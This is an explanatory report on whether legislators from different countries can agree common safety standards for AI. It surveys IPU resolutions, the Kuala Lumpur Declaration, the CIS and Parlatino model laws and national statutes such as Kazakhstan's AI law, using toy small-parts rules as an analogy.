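# Can legislators from different countries agree common safety standards for AI?

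## What is a common AI safety standard, and what can legislators do about one?

An AI safety standard is a requirement for how people build, test, use or report on an AI system so that it does not harm anyone. It becomes a common standard when several countries apply it or accept one another's versions as good enough. Legislators from many countries have called for common standards for AI in health care and for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They mostly do so at meetings that have no power to make law.

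The argument for common rules starts from the fact that a developer can train a model in one country and offer it in dozens of others on the same day. The EU commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October 2026, "Artificial intelligence knows no border" (reported by Soares, 2026, in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Countries lack shared rules, although many rules exist. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites datasets of more than 200 US state and federal laws and regulations on AI, and more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. It reports that companies are unsure which of these to follow.

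### The parts of a safety rule

Toys make a good first case because the rule is old and simple. The hazard is that children under three put things in their mouths and can choke on small ones. On 7 June 1979 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for the safety of consumer goods, approved a regulation to keep small parts out of toys for this age group (CPSC, 1979). The regulation puts a duty on whoever makes or imports the toy.

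The duty needs a clear test for what counts as small. CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling* describes one that uses a cylinder about the size of a young child's fully expanded throat. A toy fails if it fits entirely inside the cylinder, at any angle and without squeezing. It also fails if a piece that breaks off during simulated rough play fits inside. Makers and importers must certify that their products pass, and the commission enforces the ban.

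The commission can impose fines of up to $120,000 for one violation and $17.15 million for a related series, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance*. Congress requires a new schedule of maximum amounts every five years, according to CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021), so the next one was due on 1 December 2026. Mondaq also counts at least five fines of more than $15 million since 2023 for failing to report a problem immediately, which is a separate offence from making a hazardous product.

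Each of these parts has an equivalent in AI. The table outlines two imagined rules, one for software that looks for lung cancer in chest scans and one for a frontier model.

| Part | Software that reads chest scans | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The software misses tumours, perhaps more often in patients unlike those in its training data | The model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon |
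| Duty | The maker must show a stated accuracy before hospitals use the software, and report serious errors afterwards | The developer must test for dangerous capabilities before release, and hold back a model that fails |
| Test | Compare the software's readings with confirmed diagnoses, for each group of patients | Specialists set the model dangerous tasks under controlled conditions and measure how much it helps |
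| Inspector | The regulator of medical devices | An AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models) or an independent auditor |
| Penalty | A fine, or withdrawal from hospitals | A fine, or loss of a licence |

The frontier column is close to real proposals. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *A democratic vision for AI governance and safety*, which dates from shortly before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, suggests that members of parliament consider licences for companies that build frontier systems. It also suggests independent audits that include tests for dangerous capabilities.

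The test is probably the hardest part to carry over to frontier models. Any laboratory with the right cylinder can check a teddy bear's eye in seconds and get the same result. A test of the scan reader can be nearly as reliable, because later examinations usually show which patients had cancer. But testers can only sample what a frontier model can do, so two competent teams may choose different tasks and reach different verdicts. Two countries could therefore enact identically worded duties and still lack a common standard, because a model that passed the test in one might fail it in the other.

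Even toy safety standards are not fully uniform. Countries around the world have adopted the small-parts requirement, according to the *Statement on Small Parts Regulation* by The Toy Association, the American industry's lobby group. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, based its international toy standard largely on the European and American ones. Yet ISO's *Safety of toys* (2000) warned that a toy that met the international standard might still fall short of national requirements where it was sold. ISO's *Safety of toys* (2025) takes more than 120 pages to compare the international, European and American standards on mechanical and physical properties alone, with separate passages on which small parts each standard exempts. Toy standards would therefore not count as "common" if the word meant identical. A more useful threshold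 is that a maker can design one product, and test it in much the same way, for several markets.

### Four things that people call standards

A politician who calls for "global AI standards" may mean any of four instruments, which differ in who writes them and whom they bind.

**Technical standards** describe a product or process in detail, often with a way to test it. Experts write them in committees at standards bodies. At ISO, the national standards bodies then vote on the draft, which is published only if at least 75% of those voting approve. Parliaments take no part in this procedure, and the standards don't bind anyone by themselves. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, from the US Commerce Department, distinguishes voluntary "standards" from "technical regulations", which governments impose.

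**Duties in national statutes** come from legislatures, which often leave the detail to a regulator. They bind the companies and people within a country's jurisdiction, including foreign companies that sell there. The best-known example for AI is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its requirements for systems it classes as high-risk include documentation and monitoring, according to Faveri and colleagues. A statute can also make an existing technical standard compulsory. In 2008 the US Congress did this with ASTM F963, a voluntary American standard, which it applied to every toy on sale in the country. Congress therefore did not have to set technical limits itself, such as how sharp a toy's edges may be.

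**Treaty obligations** bind states. Governments negotiate the text, and each state then ratifies it, often after its legislature approves. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* already requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as health or national security. Members must also give "positive consideration" to accepting other countries' regulations as equivalent to their own, but the agreement only encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or certificates. The agreement applies to "all products", which covers a hospital scanner more clearly than an AI model that customers use over the internet.

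The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it is not yet in force. Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. Signing mainly signals an intention to join. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed one ratification, by the EU, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

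Even once in force, the convention would affect AI developers only indirectly. It obliges each party to address the risks that private companies create, but lets each party decide how. Declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database show that parties plan to do this differently. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, Norway will apply the treaty's own principles to companies, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". Developers in Norway and Ukraine could therefore face quite different duties under the same treaty.

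**Soft law** covers declarations, resolutions and principles that are not legally binding. Anyone can write it, including heads of government, companies and campaigners. Legislators' resolutions on AI at international meetings are also soft law. It is not binding even when heads of government write it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI, and for a possible international oversight body. The call did not oblige any developer to test anything. Faveri and colleagues also count technical standards as soft law, which is fair as far as legal force goes. But unlike most declarations of principles, a technical standard often gives a laboratory something to measure.

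### Who can commit a country

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a country without further proof of authority. Others ordinarily need a document giving them that power, which a member of parliament visiting another country does not have. The member may not even speak for their own parliament, where they have one vote among hundreds and may sit in opposition.

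Legislatures usually act after a treaty has been negotiated. In the United States the president negotiates a treaty, and two-thirds of the senators present must then approve it. In Britain ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, but the House of Commons can delay ratification by objecting. The EU followed a similar sequence for the Council of Europe's AI convention. The European Parliament, which by then could accept or refuse the text but not rewrite it, gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

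Legislatures can approve treaties, but for AI this may not be their most useful power. They also pass laws, set budgets and question ministers. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy adds that members can summon the heads of AI companies, ask for records on security problems, and monitor whether their government keeps its international agreements. It also raises budgets, which matter because a regulator without the staff to examine a model cannot do much with a good law. It concedes that some legal powers matter only in countries with an advanced AI industry. If a country has no frontier developers, its parliament has none to license, although it can still set conditions for what companies sell to its hospitals and citizens.

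In international matters, legislators spend much of their time asking governments to act. In September 2026, Democrats in the US House of Representatives circulated a letter from their colleague Yassamin Ansari urging President Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). The letter went to the president because only the executive could open such talks. In a European Parliament debate the following month, members also pressed for international cooperation, which they wanted to include the United States and China, and several compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. Síkela, answering for the European Commission, the EU's executive, listed places where joint discussion already happens, including the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Most of those he listed are forums for governments.

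Soares also reports an internal EU dispute from the same debate. Members of the European Parliament wanted the Commission to bring back a draft law on AI liability that it had withdrawn, and the Commission defended its decision. The Parliament can ask for a bill but, with few exceptions, cannot introduce one. Most national parliaments formally have more freedom, but a government with a majority usually decides which bills get debated.

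### Where legislators meet

An interparliamentary body is a standing organisation whose members are parliaments, or individual legislators, from several countries. Such forums have multiplied over recent decades, according to The Loop's *National legislators in global governance*, a political science blog. There are four main kinds:

- The worldwide body is the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), which dates from 1889 and has 183 of the world's 188 national parliaments as members, by the count in Inter-Parliamentary Union's *About us*.
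- Regional assemblies gather delegations from one part of the world, often as an organ of an international organisation, as the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe does.
- Single-issue networks recruit individual legislators who share an interest in one subject, such as disarmament or AI, and who usually speak for themselves.
- Bilateral groups, often under the name of friendship groups, connect members of one parliament with their counterparts in a single other country.

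The European Parliament belongs to none of these. Voters elect its members directly, and it makes binding EU law together with the member states' governments.

Delegates to a parliamentary assembly come from each major political group in a national parliament, as Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *What is a parliamentary assembly?* points out, whereas diplomats represent the government of the day. This could matter for AI because an opposition member who helps to draft a text this year may be a minister when a bill comes up. That is a reason to take the assemblies' meetings seriously, but it doesn't give them legal force.

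The question of whether legislators from different countries can agree common safety standards therefore has two parts. The first is whether legislators from competing countries can settle on the same text. A resolution with enough votes would show that they can. The second is whether their agreement changes what AI developers must do. Evidence for that has to come from national law, and from developers who ran a test or held back a product because that law required it.

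## What have legislators from different countries agreed on AI so far?

Legislators from competing countries have agreed on joint texts about AI several times since 2024. Most of these texts come from the IPU, the worldwide organisation of parliaments. Over time, the legislators have become more alarmed about AI, but no more precise about what developers should have to do.

### The two resolutions of 2024

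In March 2024, delegates to an Inter-Parliamentary Union assembly in Geneva passed *Addressing the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapon systems*, a resolution on weapons that can find and attack targets without human intervention. It is probably the most specific text on AI that legislators from many countries have agreed on. The resolution urges parliaments to regulate such weapons in national law and to prohibit those that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. It also cites the UN Secretary-General's call for governments to adopt a binding treaty by 2026.

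But the delegates said parliaments should legislate only "once international agreement has been reached" on what an autonomous weapon is and how full autonomy differs from partial autonomy, and once there is a consensus on what "meaningful human control" means. They noted elsewhere in the resolution that no agreed definition of the weapons exists. A parliament could therefore follow the resolution and do nothing until diplomats had settled all three terms.

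Members of parliament from more than 140 countries approved the resolution, according to IPU (2024). The official text describes this as adoption by consensus, which at the IPU leaves room for objections. A footnote lists 13 countries that had some:

- India, Iran and Russia opposed the entire text.
- China and Lithuania had a reservation about the entire text.
- Australia, New Zealand and the UK had reservations about several paragraphs.
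- Canada found two paragraphs too prescriptive for national governments, including the one that urges parliaments to legislate.
- South Korea and Türkiye had reservations about several paragraphs, including one that mentions the 2026 deadline.
- Cuba and France objected to a definition that left out the word "lethal".

Seven months later IPU members passed a broader resolution, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024). This time they were unanimous, according to the IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resolution has 25 operative paragraphs, many of them on deepfakes, discrimination, surveillance and digital skills. It calls on parliaments to adopt or maintain "strong legal frameworks" that provide for transparency, accountability and redress for victims.

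Two of the paragraphs come close to a call for safety standards. One calls for standards that make companies disclose how they use data and how their AI systems reach decisions. The other calls for cybersecurity standards to protect AI systems and personal data from attack. Neither specifies what a company would have to disclose or how secure a system would have to be.

The text that went to the assembly does not contain the words "safe" or "safety". It calls for research into epidemic prevention and public health, but does not mention the danger that faulty AI could pose to patients. It also calls for any initiative to regulate AI to recognize national sovereignty, which leaves each parliament free to set its own rules.

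The omission of safety is surprising, because it came up while the resolution was being prepared. The co-rapporteurs were Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, and Neema Lugangira, a Tanzanian one. Their explanatory memorandum, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (Rempel Garner and Lugangira, 2024), describes three online workshops with outside experts, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who spoke at the first. It also records a consensus at a further workshop, in March 2024, that people should use AI safely. Thailand's delegates apparently wanted the resolution to recall the UN General Assembly's support for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and to mention monitoring AI systems for possible risks. Their proposal appears in an IPU list of amendments, but not in the text that the committee sent to the assembly.

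The two votes suggest that more precise texts get less support from legislators, but the evidence is weak because the texts also covered different subjects. Governments guard their freedom to choose weapons, so delegates might have objected to even a vague text on that subject. A vote on a precise resolution about a civilian hazard, such as software that misses tumours, would be a better test.

### Kuala Lumpur and Istanbul

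Safety became prominent a year later, at a conference in Kuala Lumpur that the IPU held with Malaysia's parliament, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the UN Development Programme. More than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries met from 28 to 30 November 2025. In the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), they asked governments, companies and others "to rapidly come to an agreement on safety measures" and on red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that should be prohibited outright. They also listed AI safety among the priorities for international cooperation, and warned that the chance for parliaments to shape AI together might not last long.

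This is the clearest call for common safety rules in any of these declarations and resolutions. But the participants left the agreement to others and did not say which measures or red lines they had in mind. They did not return to the subject in their 13 recommendations for parliaments. The closest was a proposal for national dialogues on "ethical boundaries". Six are mainly about parliaments' own skills, sources of expertise, exchanges and use of AI.

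The sixth recommendation, probably the most relevant to safety, is that parliaments create or strengthen bodies that can scrutinise how people develop and use AI. Such a body could, for example, call a developer to a hearing after a serious failure. The declaration does not include a standard for judging the developer, so bodies in two countries could examine the same failure and reach opposite conclusions.

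The IPU's publicity gave the red lines more weight than the recommendations did. Its press release, *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025), mentions the red lines near the top. The five recommendations it highlights further down range from a strategy for AI to public education and research into bias, and none of them concerns red lines.

The conference programme may partly explain this. Four of the 11 sessions dealt with the future of parliaments or their own use of AI, judging by the titles in the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). One dealt with lawmaking and oversight, and another with international cooperation. Enoch Wambua, the senator who led Kenya's delegation, talked about software that could summarise committee reports, search parliamentary records and produce subtitles. He also warned that Kenya and many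 other countries were making laws much more slowly than AI was changing.

Some participants in the opening session came closer to proposing a safety rule. They observed that an AI system's data, models and computing infrastructure are often in different countries, which makes the system hard for any one country to supervise. They wanted legal mechanisms such as impact assessments, audit trails and clear lines of responsibility from one company to the next. A parliament could make each of these a duty for developers, but the declaration includes none of them.

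The text includes deadlines, which is unusual for a document of this kind. The participants called on all parliaments to report their progress by 1 June 2026, and on the organisers to publish a status report by 1 August. A parliament that ignored the request would face no penalty, but the published report could embarrass it.

The IPU's committee on democracy and human rights took up the declaration at a meeting in Istanbul on 18 April 2026, six weeks before the first of these dates. Its members passed a motion with four requests to parliaments:

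- take steps to implement the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, in line with national priorities
- choose members and staff to take part in exchanges with other parliaments
- engage in international work on AI governance, so that parliaments have a say in norms and standards
- improve their own expertise and use AI responsibly.

The motion does not mention the approaching deadline, red lines or safety measures. It came from one committee rather than the full assembly, so it has less political weight than the 2024 resolutions.

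### The IPU's warnings about extreme risks

The IPU's own publications of 2026 are bolder than the texts that its members negotiate. The notice for a webinar, the IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, names four areas of concern, which it attributes to independent experts:

- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to the command and control of nuclear weapons
- help for non-experts who want to develop biological or chemical weapons
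- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

The notice also cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for a binding international agreement on prohibitions. It argues that elected representatives must take part because the limit on risk depends on what a society is willing to accept.

That argument is persuasive for one part of a safety standard, which is deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose specialists find that a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from one in a million to one in 100,000. They can measure the change, but their expertise doesn't settle whether the public should accept the added risk in return for better medical research. Legislators have a better claim to make that choice, but a much weaker claim to design the test, and the notice doesn't suggest that they should.

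The IPU has also published an issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, on what parliaments can do about extreme risks. An opinion piece, *AI urgently requires democratic leadership*, followed on 29 September 2026. The IPU's web page *Artificial intelligence* describes the brief as a guide to practical steps for lawmakers, meant to strengthen democratic accountability and international cooperation and to support public safety. The page also lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks of AI, but the resolutions, the declaration and the Istanbul motion do not mention extinction.

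These publications are not agreements between legislators, because an organisation can publish a warning without asking Russian, Indian and British delegates to approve each sentence. They may still influence what members later agree.

### Texts from smaller groups

Parliaments also meet in smaller groups of countries. The BRICS Parliamentary Forum brings together legislators from large emerging economies, including Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Iran. It met in Brazil's National Congress in June 2025 and issued a joint declaration. According to the IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), the declaration called on national parliaments to help establish legal frameworks for "the transparent and ethical use of AI" and stressed international cooperation based on fairness and mutual respect. Participants in the session on AI wanted legislatures to take the lead in preventing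 misuse.

This wording is closer to the IPU's resolution on democracy than to the Kuala Lumpur Declaration. "Transparent and ethical" could cover safety, but it would also cover a system that published its methods but misdiagnosed patients. India, Iran and Russia had opposed the IPU's weapons resolution, and China had a reservation about the whole text. All four belong to BRICS, which suggests that their legislators will endorse general rules for AI, at least when the text leaves out weapons.

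The speakers of the G20 countries' parliaments issued joint statements in 2023 and 2024 that touch on AI. Their forum is in principle well placed to discuss frontier models because the G20 includes both the United States and China. But a speaker presides over a chamber and cannot commit its members to pass a law.

### How specific are the texts?

A text is more likely to change what developers do if it names a hazard, gives somebody a duty, sets a deadline and appoints somebody to check compliance. The table shows which of these four things each of the main texts does. The BRICS entry is based on the IPU's summary of the declaration.

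| Text | Hazard | Duty | Deadline | Someone to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPU weapons resolution, March 2024 | Weapons that attack without human control | Parliaments regulate and prohibit, once there is agreement on key terms | 2026, for a UN treaty | National investigators and prosecutors, for breaches of the laws of war |
| IPU resolution on AI and democracy, October 2024 | Deepfakes, bias, surveillance, cyberattacks and others | Parliaments pass laws on transparency, accountability and redress | None | Nobody specific |
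| BRICS declaration, June 2025 | Misuse, in general terms | Parliaments help establish legal frameworks | None | Nobody |
| Kuala Lumpur Declaration, November 2025 | Harm to elections, equality and the climate; unnamed red lines | Parliaments review laws, train members and scrutinise AI | June and August 2026, for progress reports | Parliamentary bodies at home; the organisers, for progress |
| Istanbul motion, April 2026 | Gender-based violence; other risks in general terms | Parliaments carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations | None | Nobody |
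| Webinar notice, 2026 | Four extreme risks | None | None | Nobody |

The weapons resolution is the closest to a complete rule, although its deadline is the UN's and its main duty may never take effect. The Kuala Lumpur Declaration is strong on deadlines and checking, but these mostly apply to what parliaments report about themselves. The webinar notice names the hazards of frontier AI best, but it doesn't require anyone to deal with them.

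None of the texts contains a test that a laboratory could apply to an AI system, or calls for a specific one to be developed. Including the test itself may be too much to expect of a resolution, since even statutes often leave out such detail. But delegates could have called for every developer of a frontier model to check whether the model helps people make biological weapons, for instance, and left specialists to work out how.

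In a statement to an international summit on AI, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) described AI governance as "fragmented and short on binding commitments" and warned that geopolitical competition could fragment it further.

### Who was missing?

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, so an agreement matters more if legislators from both countries are part of it. The US Congress left the Inter-Parliamentary Union in the late 1990s after a dispute over its contributions, and it is probably still outside. Nearly every other national parliament is a member.

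Even the IPU's unanimous votes on AI are less impressive than they look, because the US Congress is absent and the United States is a major AI developer. The footnote of objections to the weapons resolution does not list the United States, but this is probably because it was absent, not because it supported the resolution.

Individual American legislators can still take part in IPU events. The webinar's listed speakers include Lori Trahan, a member of the House of Representatives who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI. The list also includes Brando Benifei, who led work on the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament, and legislators from Canada and Romania. Trahan can explain American politics to the others and take their ideas back to the United States, but she cannot speak for Congress.

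China's legislature, the National People's Congress, is a member of the IPU, and its reservation about the weapons resolution shows that it took part in March 2024. If the October assembly's vote on the democracy resolution was unanimous, any Chinese delegates there must have accepted it too. But the organisers planned the webinar on extreme risks, where Chinese participation would arguably matter most, as a conversation mainly among Western legislators. It had no listed speaker from China, and the IPU offered it in English, French, Spanish and Arabic but not Chinese.

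Chinese legislators discuss AI at home. According to the IPU's tracker, some attendees at China's main annual political meetings in March 2025 proposed a dedicated AI law and measures against the misuse of face-swapping and voice-cloning. Government agencies, rather than the legislature, issued the country's main rules for generative AI, which have been in force since August 2023, according to the same tracker. Chinese delegates who agreed to a standard abroad would therefore probably need those agencies to act on it.

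The declaration from the Kuala Lumpur meeting gives the number of countries represented as 65 but does not name them, so it does not show whether anyone came from the United States or China. Sixty-five is about a third of the countries with a national parliament. The total includes devolved legislatures, so a country could be counted even if only a regional assembly sent someone. Some of the "more than 200 parliamentarians and staff" who attended could not vote on laws at home. Kenya's delegation, for example, had two legislators and two officials.

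Legislators also complain that their own governments leave them out. In their memorandum, Rempel Garner and Lugangira wrote that governments too often negotiate internationally without properly consulting parliaments, and that this logically leads to poor implementation. The resolution on democracy therefore invited the IPU to seek ways to give parliaments a voice at multilateral organisations. In July 2026, according to IPU (2026), the IPU co-hosted a side event at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and took part in two other meetings that week. This is some progress, although a side event only lets legislators give their views and doesn't give them a vote on what governments decide.

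### What did parliaments do at home?

The IPU keeps a public tracker of what national parliaments do about AI. It covered 57 countries at the time of the Kuala Lumpur conference and 68 by 25 May 2026. Some of the increase over those six months may reflect earlier activity, because IPU staff rely on information from parliaments and can add older actions when they learn of them.

The tracker also includes activity that falls well short of legislation. Its entry for Algeria includes a seminar on AI and cybercrime, and the one for Burkina Faso describes a minister explaining the country's progress to the assembly. Other entries concern substantial bills. In October 2025, Chile's Chamber of Deputies passed a bill to regulate the development and use of AI. In Bahrain, one chamber approved a 38-article AI law in April 2024, and the other was still reviewing it when the IPU last updated the entry.

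Some entries are out of date. Canada's entry describes a committee's work on Bill C-27, which would have required high-impact AI systems to meet safety and human-rights standards. The bill died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025, less than three months after Rempel Garner's resolution passed in Geneva.

Legislation that follows a declaration may have other causes. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with strict rules for high-risk AI in December 2024, two months after the IPU's resolution on democracy. But the bill dates from 2023, and the IPU lists the EU's AI Act as the bill's inspiration. The IPU also credits the act with influencing legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. A binding law in a large market may well spread further than a resolution, because foreign companies have to comply with it and foreign officials can copy its text.

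National laws resemble the IPU's resolution most closely on deepfakes. The resolution urged parliaments to act on deepfakes that involve intimate images. Since then, Colombia has increased penalties for identity fraud that uses AI, and Chile has increased them for psychological violence against women that involves deepfakes or similar technology. Cyprus has banned the sharing of AI-generated imitations of people without their explicit consent. The resolution may have helped, but legislators had plenty of other reasons to act, and most politicians already see deepfakes as a problem.

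A bill whose sponsor cites an IPU text, or a clause that copies one, would be better evidence of influence. In Kenya, the declaration has reached parliament, which is an early step but falls short of changing a law. Kenya's delegation wrote up the Kuala Lumpur conference in February 2026, reproduced the declaration and sent the report to the Speaker for "noting and necessary action".

Legislators can be much more specific when they address their own government. In September 2026 the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill covering the whole supply chain (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with the power to enforce the rules. The committee's announcement does not attribute these proposals to any IPU text, and none of the international texts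 includes a call for such a regulator.

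## How can an agreement between legislators become binding rules?

Legislators who agree on a text at an international meeting have four main ways to turn it into law at home. They can write a model law, introduce matching bills, campaign for an existing treaty, or pass a statute that directs their government to negotiate or allows regulators to accept foreign tests. In every case, the rules become binding only after the meeting, and this usually requires the consent of people who did not attend.

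| Route | What legislators do | What binds developers | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model law | Adopt a recommended statute in an interparliamentary body | Any national statute that copies it | National parliaments ignore it or take only its principles |
| Parallel bills | Introduce the same clauses in several parliaments | Each bill that passes | Bills run out of time, or amendments make them differ |
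| Treaty ratification | Press governments to submit a treaty, then approve it | The national law that carries out the treaty | Governments sign but do not ratify, or ratify without changing much |
| Instruction or recognition | Tell the government to negotiate, or let a regulator accept foreign tests | The statute, and any agreement that follows | The executive makes little effort, or the regulator does not trust foreign testers |

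### Model laws

A model law is a draft statute that an international body writes for national legislatures to adopt or adapt. The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (IPA CIS) brings together delegations from the parliaments of former Soviet republics. It adopted 32 model laws and similar documents in 2025, on subjects from radioactive waste to patronage of the arts, according to IPA CIS's *Информация об итогах деятельности Межпарламентской Ассамблеи государств — участников СНГ в 2025 году* (2026).

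The assembly's current rules, IPA CIS's *Положение о разработке модельных законодательных актов и рекомендаций Межпарламентской Ассамблеи* (2026), set out the procedure:

1. A parliament, a CIS body or part of the assembly itself proposes a model law and explains why national laws on the subject should converge.
2. A committee examines a draft and sends it to the member parliaments, which have 30 days to comment.
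3. The drafters revise the text, and the committee decides whether it is ready.
4. The full assembly adopts the text and sends it to the member parliaments.
5. Each parliament regularly reports how it has used the model law, or why it considers using it inappropriate.

This process gives developers no new duties, because the CIS rules define model laws as recommendations. The last step still puts some pressure on parliaments, because the rules make reporting an ongoing duty and require an explanation for inaction. The Kuala Lumpur Declaration set only a single date for progress reports.

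The rules also let drafters offer several versions of a clause, so each country can choose the one that suits its legal system. This probably makes a model law easier to adopt, but two parliaments could both follow it and still impose different duties.

### From the CIS assembly to Kazakhstan's statute

The CIS model law on AI took about 18 months to write. A committee approved the outline on 26 October 2023 (IPA CIS, *Concept of Model Law on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, 2023). Its members came from the parliaments of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Lawyers in the region saw a gap because national laws dealt only with particular uses of AI. *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* (Tereschenko and Tokolov, 2025) argued that a model law would provide a basis for comprehensive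 national rules.

An institute of Belarus's National Academy of Sciences wrote the model law, according to UIIP NAS of Belarus's *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025). A working group considered comments from Russia's digital ministry and from Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models, as reported in IPA CIS's *Work Continues on Draft Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024).

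The committee approved the final draft in March 2025, and the full assembly adopted it on 18 April. IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025) lists the aims as common terminology, common principles and a shared economic space. The law also provides for state support to bring AI into industry and everyday life, so safety is only one of its purposes.

Kazakhstan passed its AI law quickly. The Mazhilis, the lower house of its parliament, passed the bill at first reading on 14 May 2025, according to Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*. Parliament adopted the law on 29 October and the president signed it on 17 November, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*. Only this statute gave developers legal duties, and those duties apply only in Kazakhstan.

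IPA CIS credits the model law with the statute's terminology and several of its principles, including transparency, explainability, safety and human control. There is some doubt about this because the bill had its first reading only 26 days after the model law was adopted, which is too short a time to write a national bill from the finished text. But Kazakh legislators and experts had worked on the model law since 2023, so the bill's drafters could have used earlier versions. They could also have brought their own ideas to the model law. The assembly's account relies on information from Kazakhstan's parliament, and both institutions have an interest in showing that their joint work matters.

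Kazakhstan is the only one of the eight countries known to have used the model law in a statute. The assembly's report lists other model laws that Armenia and Belarus used, but not the one on AI. This is striking for Belarus, because its academy wrote the AI model law and its lower house drew on about 30 of the assembly's documents when it prepared legislation between 2023 and 2025.

According to *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026), Kazakhstan's statute was also the first dedicated AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union. So none of the union's other members (Armenia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Russia) had enacted the model law as a separate statute before November 2025. The known count is therefore one in eight, and even Kazakhstan took terms and principles rather than the whole text. More may follow, since the model law is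 less than two years old.

### Latin America and Africa

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino) is an assembly of delegations from national parliaments. In September 2023, one of its committees decided to write a model law on AI, which became the *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* (2024). Two of the nine people credited with the work were national legislators, one Cuban and one Uruguayan. Most of the others came from universities and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

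Parlatino's members had asked for more than a model law in July 2024, when they called for an international convention on AI and for national rules that could suspend systems whose dangers people consider unacceptable (Parlatino's *Declaración sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024)).

The assembly adopted the model law unanimously on 5 December 2024, with delegations from 20 member parliaments present, according to Parlatino's *Acta de la Reunión* (2024). That same week, Chilean legislators submitted a request to suspend Venezuela's parliament, and three of them voted against the list of candidates for the assembly's leadership. Their support for the model law suggests that legislators with serious political differences can adopt a common AI text, though this one contained little that was contentious.

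The text has 13 articles and gives people many rights, including human review of automated decisions that affect their rights, and full compensation for harm AI causes them through no fault of their own. But each country chooses its own regulator and decides most of what the regulator does. The regulator can punish violations under national law, but the text sets no fines. It also contains no test for any AI system. Most of the tasks it suggests for the regulator concern education, planning and publicity.

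The law comes closest to regulating frontier AI in a conceptual note, which Article 2 makes an inseparable part of the law. The note reproduces the Asilomar principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017. One of them calls for strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. A country that adopted the entire text would therefore accept this principle, but its regulator would not know which systems were covered or what their developers had to do.

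There is no clear sign that any member has enacted the model law. The Verkhovna Rada Research Service's survey of AI legislation, *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчої регламентації використання технологій штучного інтелекту в державах світу* (2026), covers laws in Peru and El Salvador and bills in Brazil, Bolivia and Venezuela. Peru passed its law in 2023, before the model law existed. El Salvador passed its law afterwards, but its parliament does not appear among the delegations that adopted the model law.

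Parlasur, the parliament of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, cited the model law's list of ethical challenges in its *Recomendación 03/2026* (2026), which also concluded that self-regulation by AI developers had proved insufficient. This is also a recommendation, so the model law has so far only moved from one advisory body to another.

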